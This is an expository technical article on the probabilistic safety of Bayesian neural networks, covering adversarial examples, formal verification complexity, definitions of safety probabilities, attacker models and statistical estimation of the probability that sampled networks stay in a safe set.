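# Probabilistic safety of stochastic neural networks: the probability that outputs stay in a safe set

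## Adversarial inputs, safe sets and networks with random weights

Probabilistic safety measures the robustness of neural networks with random weights. A neural network is a function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set by training to fit examples. In an ordinary network the weights are fixed after training, so the same input always gives the same output. In a stochastic neural network the output for a fixed input is random, because the weights, the units or some added noise are random. The main example is the Bayesian neural network (BNN), which has a probability distribution over its weights. Probabilistic safety is the probability that a network with weights drawn from this distribution maps every input in a chosen region to an acceptable output. It combines the verification of ordinary networks against small malicious changes to their inputs with the Bayesian treatment of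 uncertainty about weights.

### Adversarial examples

A network can classify nearly all its test images correctly and still fail on images that look the same to a person. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would move each correctly classified image into another class. The search succeeded on every sample they tried, and the changes were hard to see. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise rarely produces them. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely legible, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly. Changes chosen for that network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to zero.

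Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to small changes adding up over many inputs. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and an attacker may move each input by at most ε. By moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the attacker shifts the sum by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, have 3,072 input values. With ε = 8/255 and weights of size 0.1, the shift is about 9.6. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.17.

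Goodfellow and colleagues approximated a whole network's training loss by a linear function around the input, then moved every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. This takes a single gradient computation. On images of digits with ε = 0.25, it gave a shallow classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a multi-layer one 89.4%.

More than a decade later, the weakness remains. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack at ε = 8/255. Adversarial training, which puts adversarial examples into the training data, helps but lowers accuracy on clean images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at the same attack strength. The most robust has 75.28% accuracy under attack. Its clean accuracy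 is 93.6%, which is 5.9 points below that of the best conventional model.

Figures for accuracy under attack are also optimistic. Salvatore and colleagues point out that an image counts as robust in these figures when a fixed set of attack programs fails on it, and a stronger attack might still succeed. A guarantee has to cover every input the attacker could choose, including those no attack program has tried.

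### The specification (T, S)

Stating such a guarantee takes two sets. The input region T contains every input an adversary may choose, and is usually a small ball around one test input x*. The safe set S contains the acceptable outputs. An ordinary network f is robust for the specification (T, S) if

f(x) ∈ S for every x in T.

If the adversary may change each input value by at most ε, T is a box in which the i-th value ranges from x*ᵢ − ε to x*ᵢ + ε. If T has another shape, Wicker, Patane and colleagues enclose it in a box (*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2023). A proof for the box also holds for T, but a failure on the box leaves open whether T is safe, since the input that fails may lie outside T.

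The usual way to describe S is by linear inequalities on the output vector y:

S = { y : C y + d ≥ 0 },

where C is a matrix, d is a vector, and each row states one condition. Take a classifier that gives a score to each of three classes and picks the highest, and suppose the first class is correct. "The class does not change" then means y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0 and y₁ − y₃ ≥ 0. So C has the rows (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1), and d is zero. With K classes there are K − 1 rows, each with +1 for the true class and −1 for one rival. (A reader who consults the paper by Wicker and colleagues will find the opposite signs in its text. Those describe the outputs of a successful attack.)

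In regression the output is a number, and the natural requirement is that it stays within δ of a reference value y*. This takes two rows, y − y* + δ ≥ 0 and −y + y* + δ ≥ 0, so C is the column (1, −1) and d is (δ − y*, δ + y*). In *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) train a BNN on 50 noisy points from the curve y = x³ and ask whether inputs between −0.2 and 0.2 give outputs between −5 and 5, so y* = 0 and δ = 5. The true curve stays within 0.008 of zero on that interval, so nearly all of S allows for error in the learned network.

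Linear inequalities always describe a convex set. The outputs that meet a requirement such as "the output is one of these two classes" do not always form a convex set, so this requirement needs a union of several safe sets.

### Why deciding robustness is hard

Most of the theory concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, z). A unit passes on a positive value unchanged (on) and replaces a negative one with zero (off). If we fix which units are on and which are off, the network becomes a linear function plus a constant. Looking for an input in T that violates one row of C y + d ≥ 0 is then a linear program, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

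Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that no shortcut avoids this in general, because deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every other problem in NP.

The proof encodes 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, as a network. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find truth values that satisfy all of them. Let an input of 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The expression 1 − x negates x. The expression 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) equals 1 if at least one of its three inputs is 1, and 0 if all are 0, so it evaluates one clause. The sum over m clauses is exactly m when the assignment satisfies the formula. A tool that could quickly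 determine whether the network's output ever reaches m would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired two gaps in the argument. Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction has to rule out values such as ½, but the component that Katz and colleagues added for this purpose accepts ½. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The 2017 proof also used a violating input as the certificate without showing that one with a manageable number of digits exists. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off pattern as the certificate and solved the linear program, which gives the missing bound on the number of digits. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, so the hardness does not come from depth.

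Deciding whether some input in T violates the requirement is NP-complete. The opposite problem, deciding whether every input is safe, is coNP-complete, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes. Papers on BNNs usually call both NP-complete. The difference matters little for running time, but it explains why, in practice, one bad input is enough to refute a safety claim while a proof of safety has to account for all of T.

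These are all worst-case results, and particular networks can be much easier. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on 45 prototype networks for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft, with 300 ReLUs each. They proved, for instance, that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is sufficiently close and on a collision course. The verifier waits as long as it can before considering separately whether a ReLU is on or off, and for many ReLUs it never has to.

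### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it also certifies every true claim, given enough time. A complete verifier ends with either a violating input or a proof that none exists.

Incomplete verifiers are faster than complete ones but leave some cases undecided. A common method is bound propagation, which computes guaranteed output ranges layer by layer. If the final range lies inside S, the network is safe on T. If part of the range falls outside S, the verifier cannot determine whether the network is unsafe or the range is just too wide. Complete verifiers typically respond by splitting the problem into cases, for example one with a given ReLU on and one with it off, and bounding each case again. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the complete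 search as taking exponential time in the worst case and the incomplete relaxation as taking polynomial time.

The strongest current tools combine the two. α,β-CROWN, which uses bound propagation inside a search over cases, placed first among thirteen tools in the annual verification competition reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The scoring puts heavy weight on soundness, with 10 points for a correct verdict, none for a timeout and a 150-point penalty for a wrong verdict.

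A soundness guarantee may not hold for a network as it actually runs, because many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers while computers use rounded arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues point out that an input very close to the boundary of S can be safe or unsafe depending on the software that evaluates the network. The organisers fixed one software version to make such cases reproducible, but acknowledge that this does not settle which verdict is right.

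### From one network to a distribution over networks

Everything so far assumes that the weights are known constants. Bayesian learning treats them as uncertain. Write w for the vector of all weights and f^w for the ordinary network with those weights. The modeller starts with a prior p(w), a distribution that expresses which weights are plausible before any data. The likelihood p(D | w) measures how well the network f^w accounts for the training data D. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

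p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w).

Probability shifts from weight vectors that fit the data badly to those that fit it well. Many different vectors usually fit about equally well, so the posterior remains spread out.

To predict the output y for a new input x, a BNN averages over all the networks in the posterior. The result is the posterior predictive distribution:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

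In classification, each network f^w turns its scores into class probabilities, and the BNN averages these over the posterior. If networks with half the posterior probability assign 0.9 to "speed limit" and the rest assign it 0.3, the BNN assigns it 0.6. The average doesn't show this difference, which matters when assessing the safety of the individual networks.

Computing the exact posterior is infeasible for a network of useful size, because the network is nonlinear and the integrals run over thousands or millions of weights. Three approximations are common, and they produce different kinds of object.

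Variational inference approximates the posterior by the closest distribution q(w) in a simple family, found by minimising a measure of divergence between the two. The family usually consists of Gaussians in which all weights are independent, so each weight has just a mean and a variance. The density then has an explicit formula, and the probability that every weight falls in its own given interval is a product of one-dimensional Gaussian probabilities. However, such a q(w) cannot represent dependence between weights, for instance when one can grow only if another shrinks.

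Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) does not assume that the posterior has a particular shape. It treats the weight vector as the position of a particle and simulates the particle's motion over a landscape that is lower where the posterior density is higher, with random pushes between stretches of motion. This produces a list of sampled weight vectors. As the run gets longer, the fraction of samples in any region approaches that region's posterior probability, but any actual run is finite, and the samples give no formula for the probability of a region.

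Monte Carlo dropout is based on dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at each step to reduce overfitting. Users normally turn dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, so each prediction uses a fresh random mask of active units. The trained weights stay fixed, and each mask selects a different smaller network. Monte Carlo dropout is the easiest of the three to add to an existing network, and its distribution is discrete, with at most 2ⁿ networks for n units that can drop out.

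A probability computed from any of these approximate posteriors refers to the approximation, q(w). A proof about q(w) applies to the BNN that someone will actually run, but it applies to the exact posterior only to the extent that q(w) resembles it.

Drawing one weight vector turns a BNN into an ordinary network, which either satisfies the specification (T, S) or violates it. For example, if f^w(x) = wx, T = [−1, 1] and S = [−1.5, 1.5], then w = 1.2 satisfies the specification, but w = 1.8 violates it because the output at x = 1 is 1.8. A posterior centred on 1 may well produce both weights.

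Whether a real network satisfies a specification cannot be read off its weights, and each network sampled from a distribution over weights is as hard to verify as a fixed one. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that adding slight Gaussian noise to every weight leaves exact verification intractable in the worst case, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. Verifying a whole range of weights at once can be harder still, as Wurm (2026) showed in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* for networks that reuse a weight on more than one connection. Because some sampled networks satisfy the specification and others do not, robustness no longer has a yes-or-no answer. The quantity of interest is the probability that a sampled network satisfies the specification.

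## What the probability of staying safe means

Suppose a BNN draws its weights w from the distribution q(w). In their 2020 paper, Wicker and colleagues define the network's probabilistic safety for the specification (T, S) as

P_safe(T, S) = Prob over w ~ q ( f^w(x) ∈ S for every x in T ).

A sampled network counts as unsafe if it fails on even one input in T. The probability is taken only over the weights, not over inputs, so an input that would almost never occur counts as much as a typical one.

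An ordinary network with fixed weights w₀ is the special case in which q puts all its probability on w₀ (a Dirac measure). P_safe is then 1 if the network satisfies the specification and 0 if it does not. A general method for computing P_safe exactly must therefore be at least as powerful as a complete verifier for ordinary networks. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) also uses Dirac measures to treat every deterministic classifier as a special case of a randomised one.

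### The set of safe weights

Let H be the set of all weight vectors whose networks pass:

H = { w : f^w(x) ∈ S for every x in T }.

P_safe is the probability that w lands in H, so

P_safe(T, S) = ∫_H q(w) dw.

Writing P_safe as the probability of H under q only restates the definition, but it turns a question about random functions into one about the size of a set. The probability of any known part of H is a lower bound on P_safe. The probabilities of H and its complement add up to 1, so subtracting the probability of any known part of the complement from 1 gives an upper bound.

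For the earlier one-weight network f^w(x) = wx, with T = [−1, 1] and S = [−1.5, 1.5], H is the interval [−1.5, 1.5]. If q is a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the upper end of H lies one standard deviation above the mean and the lower end lies five below it, so P_safe is about 0.84.

The probability of H always exists for the usual networks. Their outputs vary continuously with the weights and S is a closed set, so the weights that are safe at one given input form a closed set. H is the intersection of these sets over all x in T, so it is closed too. H can still consist of separate pieces. For example, let f^w(x) = w₁w₂x, let T contain only the input 1, and let S require an output of at least 1. Then H contains the pairs with w₁w₂ ≥ 1, which form one piece where both weights are positive and another where both are negative. The pairs (2, 2) and (−2, −2) are safe, but their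 average (0, 0) is unsafe because it gives an output of 0.

That last point matters in federated learning, where several clients train on their own data and a server combines the results. Mohammadi, Badiei and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport*, consider a server that draws one weight vector from each client's posterior and deploys their weighted average. Each client may have a high P_safe, yet the averaged network can be unsafe. The relevant probability is the one under the distribution of the averaged weights, since those are what the deployed network uses. (Their paper writes S for the set of safe weights, not for the set of safe outputs.)

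### From Gaussian processes to Bayesian networks

The term comes from the study of random dynamical systems, where probabilistic safety concerns the chance that a system stays out of dangerous states. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, applied the idea to adversarial inputs. A Gaussian process is a random function z whose values at any finite list of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. As with a BNN, training data turn a prior over functions into a posterior, but for a Gaussian process the posterior has an exact formula. Cardelli and colleagues asked how likely it is that a function drawn from this posterior falls by more than δ somewhere in T, compared with its value at the test point x*:

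φ = Prob ( z(x*) − z(x) > δ for some x in T ).

The safety probability is 1 − φ. Computing it exactly is out of reach, because T contains infinitely many inputs, but Gaussian processes have a well-developed theory of their largest values. The bound starts from δ and subtracts two things: the largest change in the posterior mean over T, and a bound on the expected size of the largest random fluctuation around that mean. If what remains, η, is positive, then

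φ ≤ exp(−η² / 2ξ),

where ξ is the largest variance of the difference between z(x*) and z(x) over T. Say δ = 1, the mean changes by at most 0.1, the fluctuation term is 0.3 and ξ = 0.04. Then η = 0.6 and φ is at most exp(−4.5), or about 0.011, so a sampled function is safe with probability of at least 0.989.

Fully connected BNNs approach Gaussian processes as their layers become infinitely wide, so the bound gives some information about very wide networks. For a network of finite size, it has an error that nobody can compute, as Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*. They therefore define two versions of the measure directly for BNNs. The first is the probability that the class probabilities change by more than δ somewhere in T. The second is the probability that the class label changes when labels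 are also drawn at random from those class probabilities. If a network gives two classes nearly equal probability throughout T, the class probabilities change little, so the first version can rate the network as robust. The second tends to give it a low probability of safety because the sampled labels often differ.

The Gaussian-process and BNN papers by Cardelli and colleagues both compare each sampled function with its own output at x*. Wicker and colleagues (2020) instead check whether the output lies in a fixed safe set S. Suppose a sampled network labels every image in T "warning sign" when the true label is "speed limit". It passes a test that only checks whether the output class changes, but fails if S requires the true label. The new definition includes the older one as the case where the network f^w(x) is replaced by the difference f^w(x) − f^w(x*) and S contains the differences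 of size at most δ.

Terminology varies between papers. Wicker and colleagues called the measure "probabilistic safety" in 2020 and "probabilistic robustness" in 2023. The 2019 paper by Cardelli and colleagues formally defines "probabilistic robustness" as the probability that a bad input exists, so a higher value is worse. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) uses the broader term "probabilistic specifications", which also covers uncertain inputs.

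In control, *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) uses the term Bayesian forward invariance for a guarantee on the posterior probability that a system's whole trajectory stays in the safe set. The guarantee must hold for each starting state in that set. Whether a condition is inside or outside the probability can completely change the answer. Here, "at all times" is inside, like "for every x in T" in P_safe, while "for each starting state" is outside.

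### Safety at one input at a time

Moving "for every x in T" outside the probability gives the pointwise safety probability:

inf over x in T of Prob over w ~ q ( f^w(x) ∈ S ).

Here inf means the smallest value, or the value approached from above if no input attains it. *Verification of deep probabilistic models* (2018) proposed a guarantee of this form for networks with random internal variables, requiring that for every input in a given set, the output has the desired property with high probability. The paper does not require safety for every value of the random variables because Gaussian variables can, very rarely, take extreme values that produce garbage outputs. A guarantee that covered those values would usually be unobtainable.

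P_safe is never larger than the pointwise safety probability. To see why, choose any input x₀ in T. Every network that is safe on all of T is also safe at x₀, so H lies inside the set of weights that are safe at x₀, and P_safe ≤ Prob( f^w(x₀) ∈ S ). This holds for every choice of x₀, including the worst one. (Wicker and colleagues prove the same inequality in 2020 with a longer calculation, in which several lines print "∈ S" where the argument needs "∉ S".)

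The two measures agree if the same inputs are the hardest for every network. In the example f^w(x) = wx, any network that fails at all also fails at x = 1, so both equal 0.84. They come apart when different networks fail in different places. Suppose q gives probability 1/3 to each of three classifiers, and T contains three inputs:

| | Input a | Input b | Input c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | wrong | right | right |
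| Network 2 | right | wrong | right |
| Network 3 | right | right | wrong |

P_safe is the total probability of the rows without an error. Every row has an error, so P_safe = 0. The pointwise measure is the probability of a correct answer in the worst column. Every column has two correct answers out of three, so this measure equals 2/3. With n networks that each fail at a different one of n inputs, the pointwise value rises to 1 − 1/n while P_safe stays at zero. The pointwise safety probability can therefore be 0.99 even when every network is vulnerable.

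Cardelli and colleagues (2018) motivate their measure with a milder case. They take ten inputs at which a random function is safe with probability 0.85 each, independently of the others. The function is safe at all ten with probability 0.85¹⁰, about 0.197. Independence is doing the work here. If the same 15% of functions failed at every input, the joint probability would be 0.85, and if the failures overlapped as little as possible it would be zero. In general, for N inputs that each fail with probability ε,

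1 − Nε ≤ P_safe ≤ 1 − ε.

The lower bound becomes useless as N grows, and a ball around an image contains infinitely many inputs. Nearby inputs tend to give similar outputs, so the true value for a real network is often well above this bound, but the pointwise probabilities alone are not enough to determine how far above.

### When the network averages or votes

P_safe describes individual networks drawn from q, and takes no account of how someone turns their outputs into a decision. A BNN usually decides from the whole distribution. Wicker and colleagues cover this case in their 2023 paper with decision robustness: if ŷ(x) is the BNN's final decision at x, then the decision is robust when

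ŷ(x) ∈ S for every x in T.

The form of ŷ depends on the loss function. In regression, the best decision is the mean output over q under squared error and the median under absolute error. In classification, when all mistakes are equally bad, it is the class with the highest averaged probability. If some mistakes are worse than others, the required probability changes. For example, if wrongly calling a patient healthy is nine times as bad as wrongly calling one ill, the decision should be "healthy" only when the averaged probability of that class exceeds 0.9. Decision robustness is a yes-or-no property, because averaging over all of q removes the randomness. Bounding the average over a whole input region requires its own methods.

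A BNN can be decision-robust even when P_safe is zero. In the table above, two of the three networks are correct at each input, so a majority vote is always correct. If each network assigns probability 1 to the class it chooses, the correct class has an average probability of 2/3 at every input, so the averaged prediction is also correct.

Conversely, P_safe can be above one half while the BNN picks the wrong class. Consider two classes, and let S require that the right class get more than half the probability. Suppose 60% of the networks give the right class a probability of 0.51 everywhere in T, and the other 40% give it 0. Then P_safe = 0.6, but the averaged probability of the right class is 0.6 × 0.51 = 0.306, so the BNN picks the wrong class. A majority vote would pick the right one, because it counts each network equally, regardless of confidence.

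When S means "the right class wins" and P_safe exceeds 1/2, a majority vote over q is right at every input in T, because the networks in H all vote for the right class and hold more than half the probability. Likewise, in regression, the median output stays in S when S is an interval. A vote among a few sampled networks is less reliable. With P_safe = 0.6 and eleven independent draws, the probability that at least six networks are safe, which makes the majority vote right on all of T, is 0.75.

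The averaged probability has no such protection, whatever value of P_safe below 1 we choose. Let p = P_safe, and suppose every safe network gives the right class at least probability s. The unsafe networks may give it zero, so the guaranteed average is only ps. If S merely requires more than 1/2, s can be so close to 1/2 that ps falls below it, even with p = 0.99. The cure is to demand a margin in S. The average is certain to exceed 1/2 if

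s > 1 / (2p).

When p = 0.6, each safe network must assign the correct class a probability above 0.833, but when p = 0.95, a probability above 0.526 is enough.

Mohammadi and colleagues instead require the raw score of the true class to exceed every other score by a margin of at least δ. This still fits the linear description of S, with −δ in each entry of d where an ordinary classification requirement has zero. After the softmax function converts the scores into class probabilities, the margin guarantees that s ≥ 1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−δ)) for K classes. With ten classes and P_safe = 0.9, a margin of about 2.43 is enough to protect the averaged prediction. Their definition also allows δ = 0, which gives the averaged prediction no protection.

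In regression, outputs may be unbounded, and then a margin does not help either. If 99% of networks output 0 and 1% output 1,000, the mean is 10, which is well outside S = [−5, 5] even though P_safe is 0.99. The mean, if it exists, is guaranteed to be safe only when P_safe = 1, because an average of points in a closed convex set such as S stays in the set.

Wicker and colleagues (2020) state a general link between the two measures that needs a correction. For a safe set of the form S = { y : yᵢ > a } with a > 0, they give

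a · P_safe(T, S) ≤ inf over x in T of E[ fᵢ^w(x) ],

where E is the average over q. The step behind it is Markov's inequality, which says that a variable Z with no negative values satisfies a · Prob(Z ≥ a) ≤ E[Z]. Their statement leaves out the condition that outputs cannot be negative. Let T contain one input, let the output be 2 or −10 with probability 1/2 each, and set a = 1. Then a · P_safe = 0.5, while the average output is −4. The inequality does hold for class probabilities, which are never negative. In the example with 60% of networks at 0.51, setting a = 0.5 gives a lower bound of 0.3, very close to the actual average of 0.306. For outputs that never fall below −b, adding b to every output before using Markov's inequality gives a valid version: (a + b) · P_safe − b is at most the smallest average.

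### Which attacker each measure describes

Each measure corresponds to a different assumption about what an attacker knows when choosing the input. Suppose the operator draws one network, and an attacker with unlimited computing power can see its weights. The attacker succeeds exactly when some input in T makes that network's output leave the safe set, which happens with probability 1 − P_safe. This model suits a product that ships with a single drawn network, since a buyer may be able to extract the weights or probe the device for months.

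Now suppose the attacker knows q but must choose the input before the network is drawn. The best choice is the input at which the drawn network is most likely to fail, and it succeeds with probability 1 minus the pointwise safety probability. Choosing at random among several inputs does not help, because the success rate is then an average of the rates for the individual inputs. The inequality between P_safe and the pointwise measure therefore means that an attacker who sees the draw first does at least as well as one who doesn't.

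*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) notes that such systems have no fixed set of adversarial examples, because the same altered image may fool the classifier under one draw and not under another. The paper therefore measures success through a game in which the attacker submits inputs to the random classifier. The pointwise safety probability covers only a single attempt. If the system draws new weights for every query and each attempt succeeds with probability 1/3, as in the table above, then at least one of five attempts with the same input succeeds with probability 0.87.

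*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) gives a small example in which hiding the random draw from the attacker improves safety. Two classifiers use the scores f₁(x) = −x − 1/2 and f₂(x) = x − 1/2, and predict the positive class when the score is above zero. Both correctly classify the input 0 as negative. An attacker can move it to −1, where f₁ errs, or to 1, where f₂ errs. Each classifier alone is therefore vulnerable. If a coin flip chooses between them and the attacker sees the result, the attacker can still always cause an error, so P_safe is 0. If the attacker must move the input before the flip, either move works half the time, and the pointwise safety probability is 1/2. Over the paper's full distribution of inputs, hiding the draw lowers the attacker's success rate from 1 to 3/4.

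Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, prove a broader result of this kind, that a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one. That advantage depends on the attacker not knowing which network was drawn. If the attacker sees the drawn weights, the success rate of a random mixture is the weighted average of its component networks' rates, so it cannot exceed the best of them. The same holds for the average of P_safe over a set of test images.

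Decision robustness describes an attacker who faces the prediction averaged over all of q. This prediction doesn't depend on a random draw, so a given input either always changes the decision or never does. In practice, a system averages a finite number of sampled networks. If it samples them afresh for each query, the outcome is partly random again, and the right measure is the pointwise one, applied to the average of the sampled networks.

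### What value is high enough

Wicker and colleagues (2023) call a BNN safe with probability at least η when P_safe ≥ η, and leave η to the user. The right value depends on how the BNN is used. For a majority vote over q, any value above 1/2 is sufficient, and a higher one does not strengthen the guarantee. For an averaged class probability, the threshold depends on the margin in S, because the guarantee requires p > 1/(2s). For a system that deploys a single draw, 1 − P_safe is the chance of deploying a network that an attacker can make fail with some input in T, so the threshold has to reflect how much harm such a failure would do.

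The risk to a fleet also depends on whether its vehicles share a draw. If P_safe = 0.99 and each of 1,000 vehicles gets its own draw, about ten of them will be vulnerable on T. If all of them get copies of one draw, there is a 99% chance that none is vulnerable and a 1% chance that all are. The expected number of vulnerable vehicles is ten in both cases.

Even a very good BNN classifier with the usual Gaussian posterior q has P_safe below 1, so requiring P_safe = 1 would exclude every such network. A classifier normally adds an adjustable constant to each class's score, and under q this constant can take any value. There is therefore a small probability that a wrong class gets a constant so large that it wins everywhere in T.

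A threshold also means little without T and S. Enlarging T or shrinking S can lower P_safe but never raise it, so a value of 0.95 for a tiny ball may be a weaker claim than 0.8 for a larger one. Each value also refers to only one region, usually around one test image. If P_safe is 0.99 around each of 100 images, the probability that a single draw is safe around all of them could be anywhere from 0 to 0.99. As with the ten inputs of the Gaussian process, different draws may fail around different images.

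A low P_safe for every class shows that a BNN is uncertain when T is a single input, but not necessarily when T is a larger region. Wicker and colleagues (2023) suggest using low values to check that a BNN is properly uncertain about inputs unlike its training data. They argue that if P_safe is low for every class, the sampled networks do not all agree on one class. In a larger region, however, P_safe can also be low because a single network predicts different classes at different points. If a network with fixed weights does this within T, P_safe is 0 for every class, even though there is only one network and so no disagreement.

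A low P_safe may be acceptable if the operator can verify networks one by one. The operator draws a network, checks it on (T, S), and discards it if it fails. With P_safe = 0.2, this takes five draws on average, and the network that passes is certain to be safe on T. But the specification has to be known before deployment, so this guarantee suits a fixed operating range, such as a set of sensor readings that a controller must handle, much better than images that nobody has taken yet.

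## Estimating the probability by testing sampled networks

P_safe is a proportion, and a random sample is enough to estimate a proportion. In their 2019 paper, Cardelli and colleagues draw a weight vector w from q, which gives an ordinary network f^w, and test that network on the specification with an existing tool. They repeat this with fresh draws and count the results. If k of n networks pass, the estimate of P_safe is p̂ = k/n. (Their formulas count the failures, which estimates 1 − P_safe, but the arithmetic is the same.)

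### How many networks to test

Let Zᵢ be 1 if the i-th network passes and 0 if it fails. If the draws are independent and the test is always right, each Zᵢ is a coin toss that comes up 1 with probability p = P_safe. The user picks a tolerated error θ and a small probability γ, and wants the estimate to miss p by more than θ with probability at most γ. Hoeffding's inequality gives

Prob( |p̂ − p| > θ ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nθ²).

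The proof uses Markov's inequality again. For any λ > 0, the estimate is too high by at least θ exactly when exp(λ Σ(Zᵢ − p)) is at least exp(λnθ). The probability of this is at most the mean of the first quantity divided by the second. Since the Zᵢ are independent, that mean is a product of n factors, and each factor is at most exp(λ²/8) because Zᵢ lies between 0 and 1. This gives the bound exp(nλ²/8 − nλθ), which is smallest at λ = 4θ, where it equals exp(−2nθ²). The same bound holds for estimates that are too low by at least θ, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

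Setting the right-hand side to at most γ and solving for n gives the sample size:

n ≥ ln(2/γ) / (2θ²).

For an error of 0.05 with 99% confidence, ln(200) is about 5.30, and dividing by 0.005 gives 1,060 networks.

The number of weights does not appear in this formula, because the proof uses only whether each sampled network passes or fails. One of the networks that Cardelli and colleagues test has 4.3 million weights, and it requires no more draws than the one-weight example f^w(x) = wx, although each test takes longer. Integrating q over H on a grid would be infeasible for a network that large, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of weights.

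Precision is expensive and confidence is cheap. Halving θ quadruples the sample, while making γ ten times smaller adds only about 460 networks at θ = 0.05. (The doctoral thesis by Wicker (2021), *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, which restates the method for P_safe, describes the growth as exponential in both. It is quadratic in 1/θ and logarithmic in 1/γ.)

Hoeffding's inequality also requires more networks than necessary. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution of k directly and contains every value of p under which the observed count would not be too unlikely. For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a requirement of 18,445 samples with Hoeffding's formula and at most 9,701 with Clopper–Pearson. The reduction is greatest when every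 network passes. If P_safe were below 0.99, the probability of 459 passes in 459 tests would be under 1%, so that result establishes P_safe ≥ 0.99 with 99% confidence.

Independent draws are easy to get from variational inference or dropout, but successive HMC samples tend to be correlated. In practice, an HMC user stores a finite list of weight vectors and predicts with that list. Then q is the uniform distribution over the list, so testing every network in the list gives P_safe exactly.

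### Stopping early

Since each coin toss requires a verification run, Cardelli and colleagues try to stop before the fixed sample size. An estimate fluctuates less when p is near 0 or 1 than when it is near 1/2, and a bound due to Massart exploits this. The difficulty is that the bound depends on p, which is unknown. The solution comes from Jegourel, Sun and Dong (2018), in *On the Sequential Massart Algorithm for Statistical Model Checking*. After each test, their algorithm computes a confidence interval [a, b] that misses p with probability at most α, where α is smaller than γ. It then puts the least favourable value in the interval, the one nearest 1/2, into Massart's bound. If the whole interval lies above 1/2, the required sample size is

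n > (2 / 9θ²) · ln(2 / (γ − α)) · (3(1 − a) + θ)(3a + θ).

The algorithm stops when it has tested that many networks or Hoeffding's number, whichever is smaller. Cardelli and colleagues use θ = γ = 0.075 and α = 0.05, for which Hoeffding's number is 292. Once a reaches 0.9, 181 networks are enough. For probabilities between about 0.23 and 0.79, the algorithm still needs all 292.

The guarantee that Cardelli and colleagues state for this scheme does not follow from the theorems they cite. The confidence interval and Massart's bound are valid for a sample size fixed in advance, but the algorithm checks the results after every test to determine whether to stop. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) compares this to repeating an experiment until the result looks right. An interval that is wrong 5%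 of the time at any given sample size is wrong at some point during the run much more often. The practical effect is probably small. Jegourel and colleagues simulated the scheme 200 times for each of seven values of p, aiming for 95% confidence, and with Clopper–Pearson intervals the estimate missed by more than θ in at most 1% of runs.

Budde and colleagues accept the Massart scheme in a two-step form. For θ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the user can allocate half of γ to a pilot sample of 200 networks. If all of them pass, P_safe is at least 0.973 with confidence 0.995. Massart's bound then requires just over 200 new networks, for a total of about 400 instead of 1,060. The size of the second sample is fixed before any of it is tested. Another fix is the confidence sequence that Kueffner and colleagues recommend, a series of slightly wider intervals that are all correct at once with probability 1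 − γ, so the user can stop at any time.

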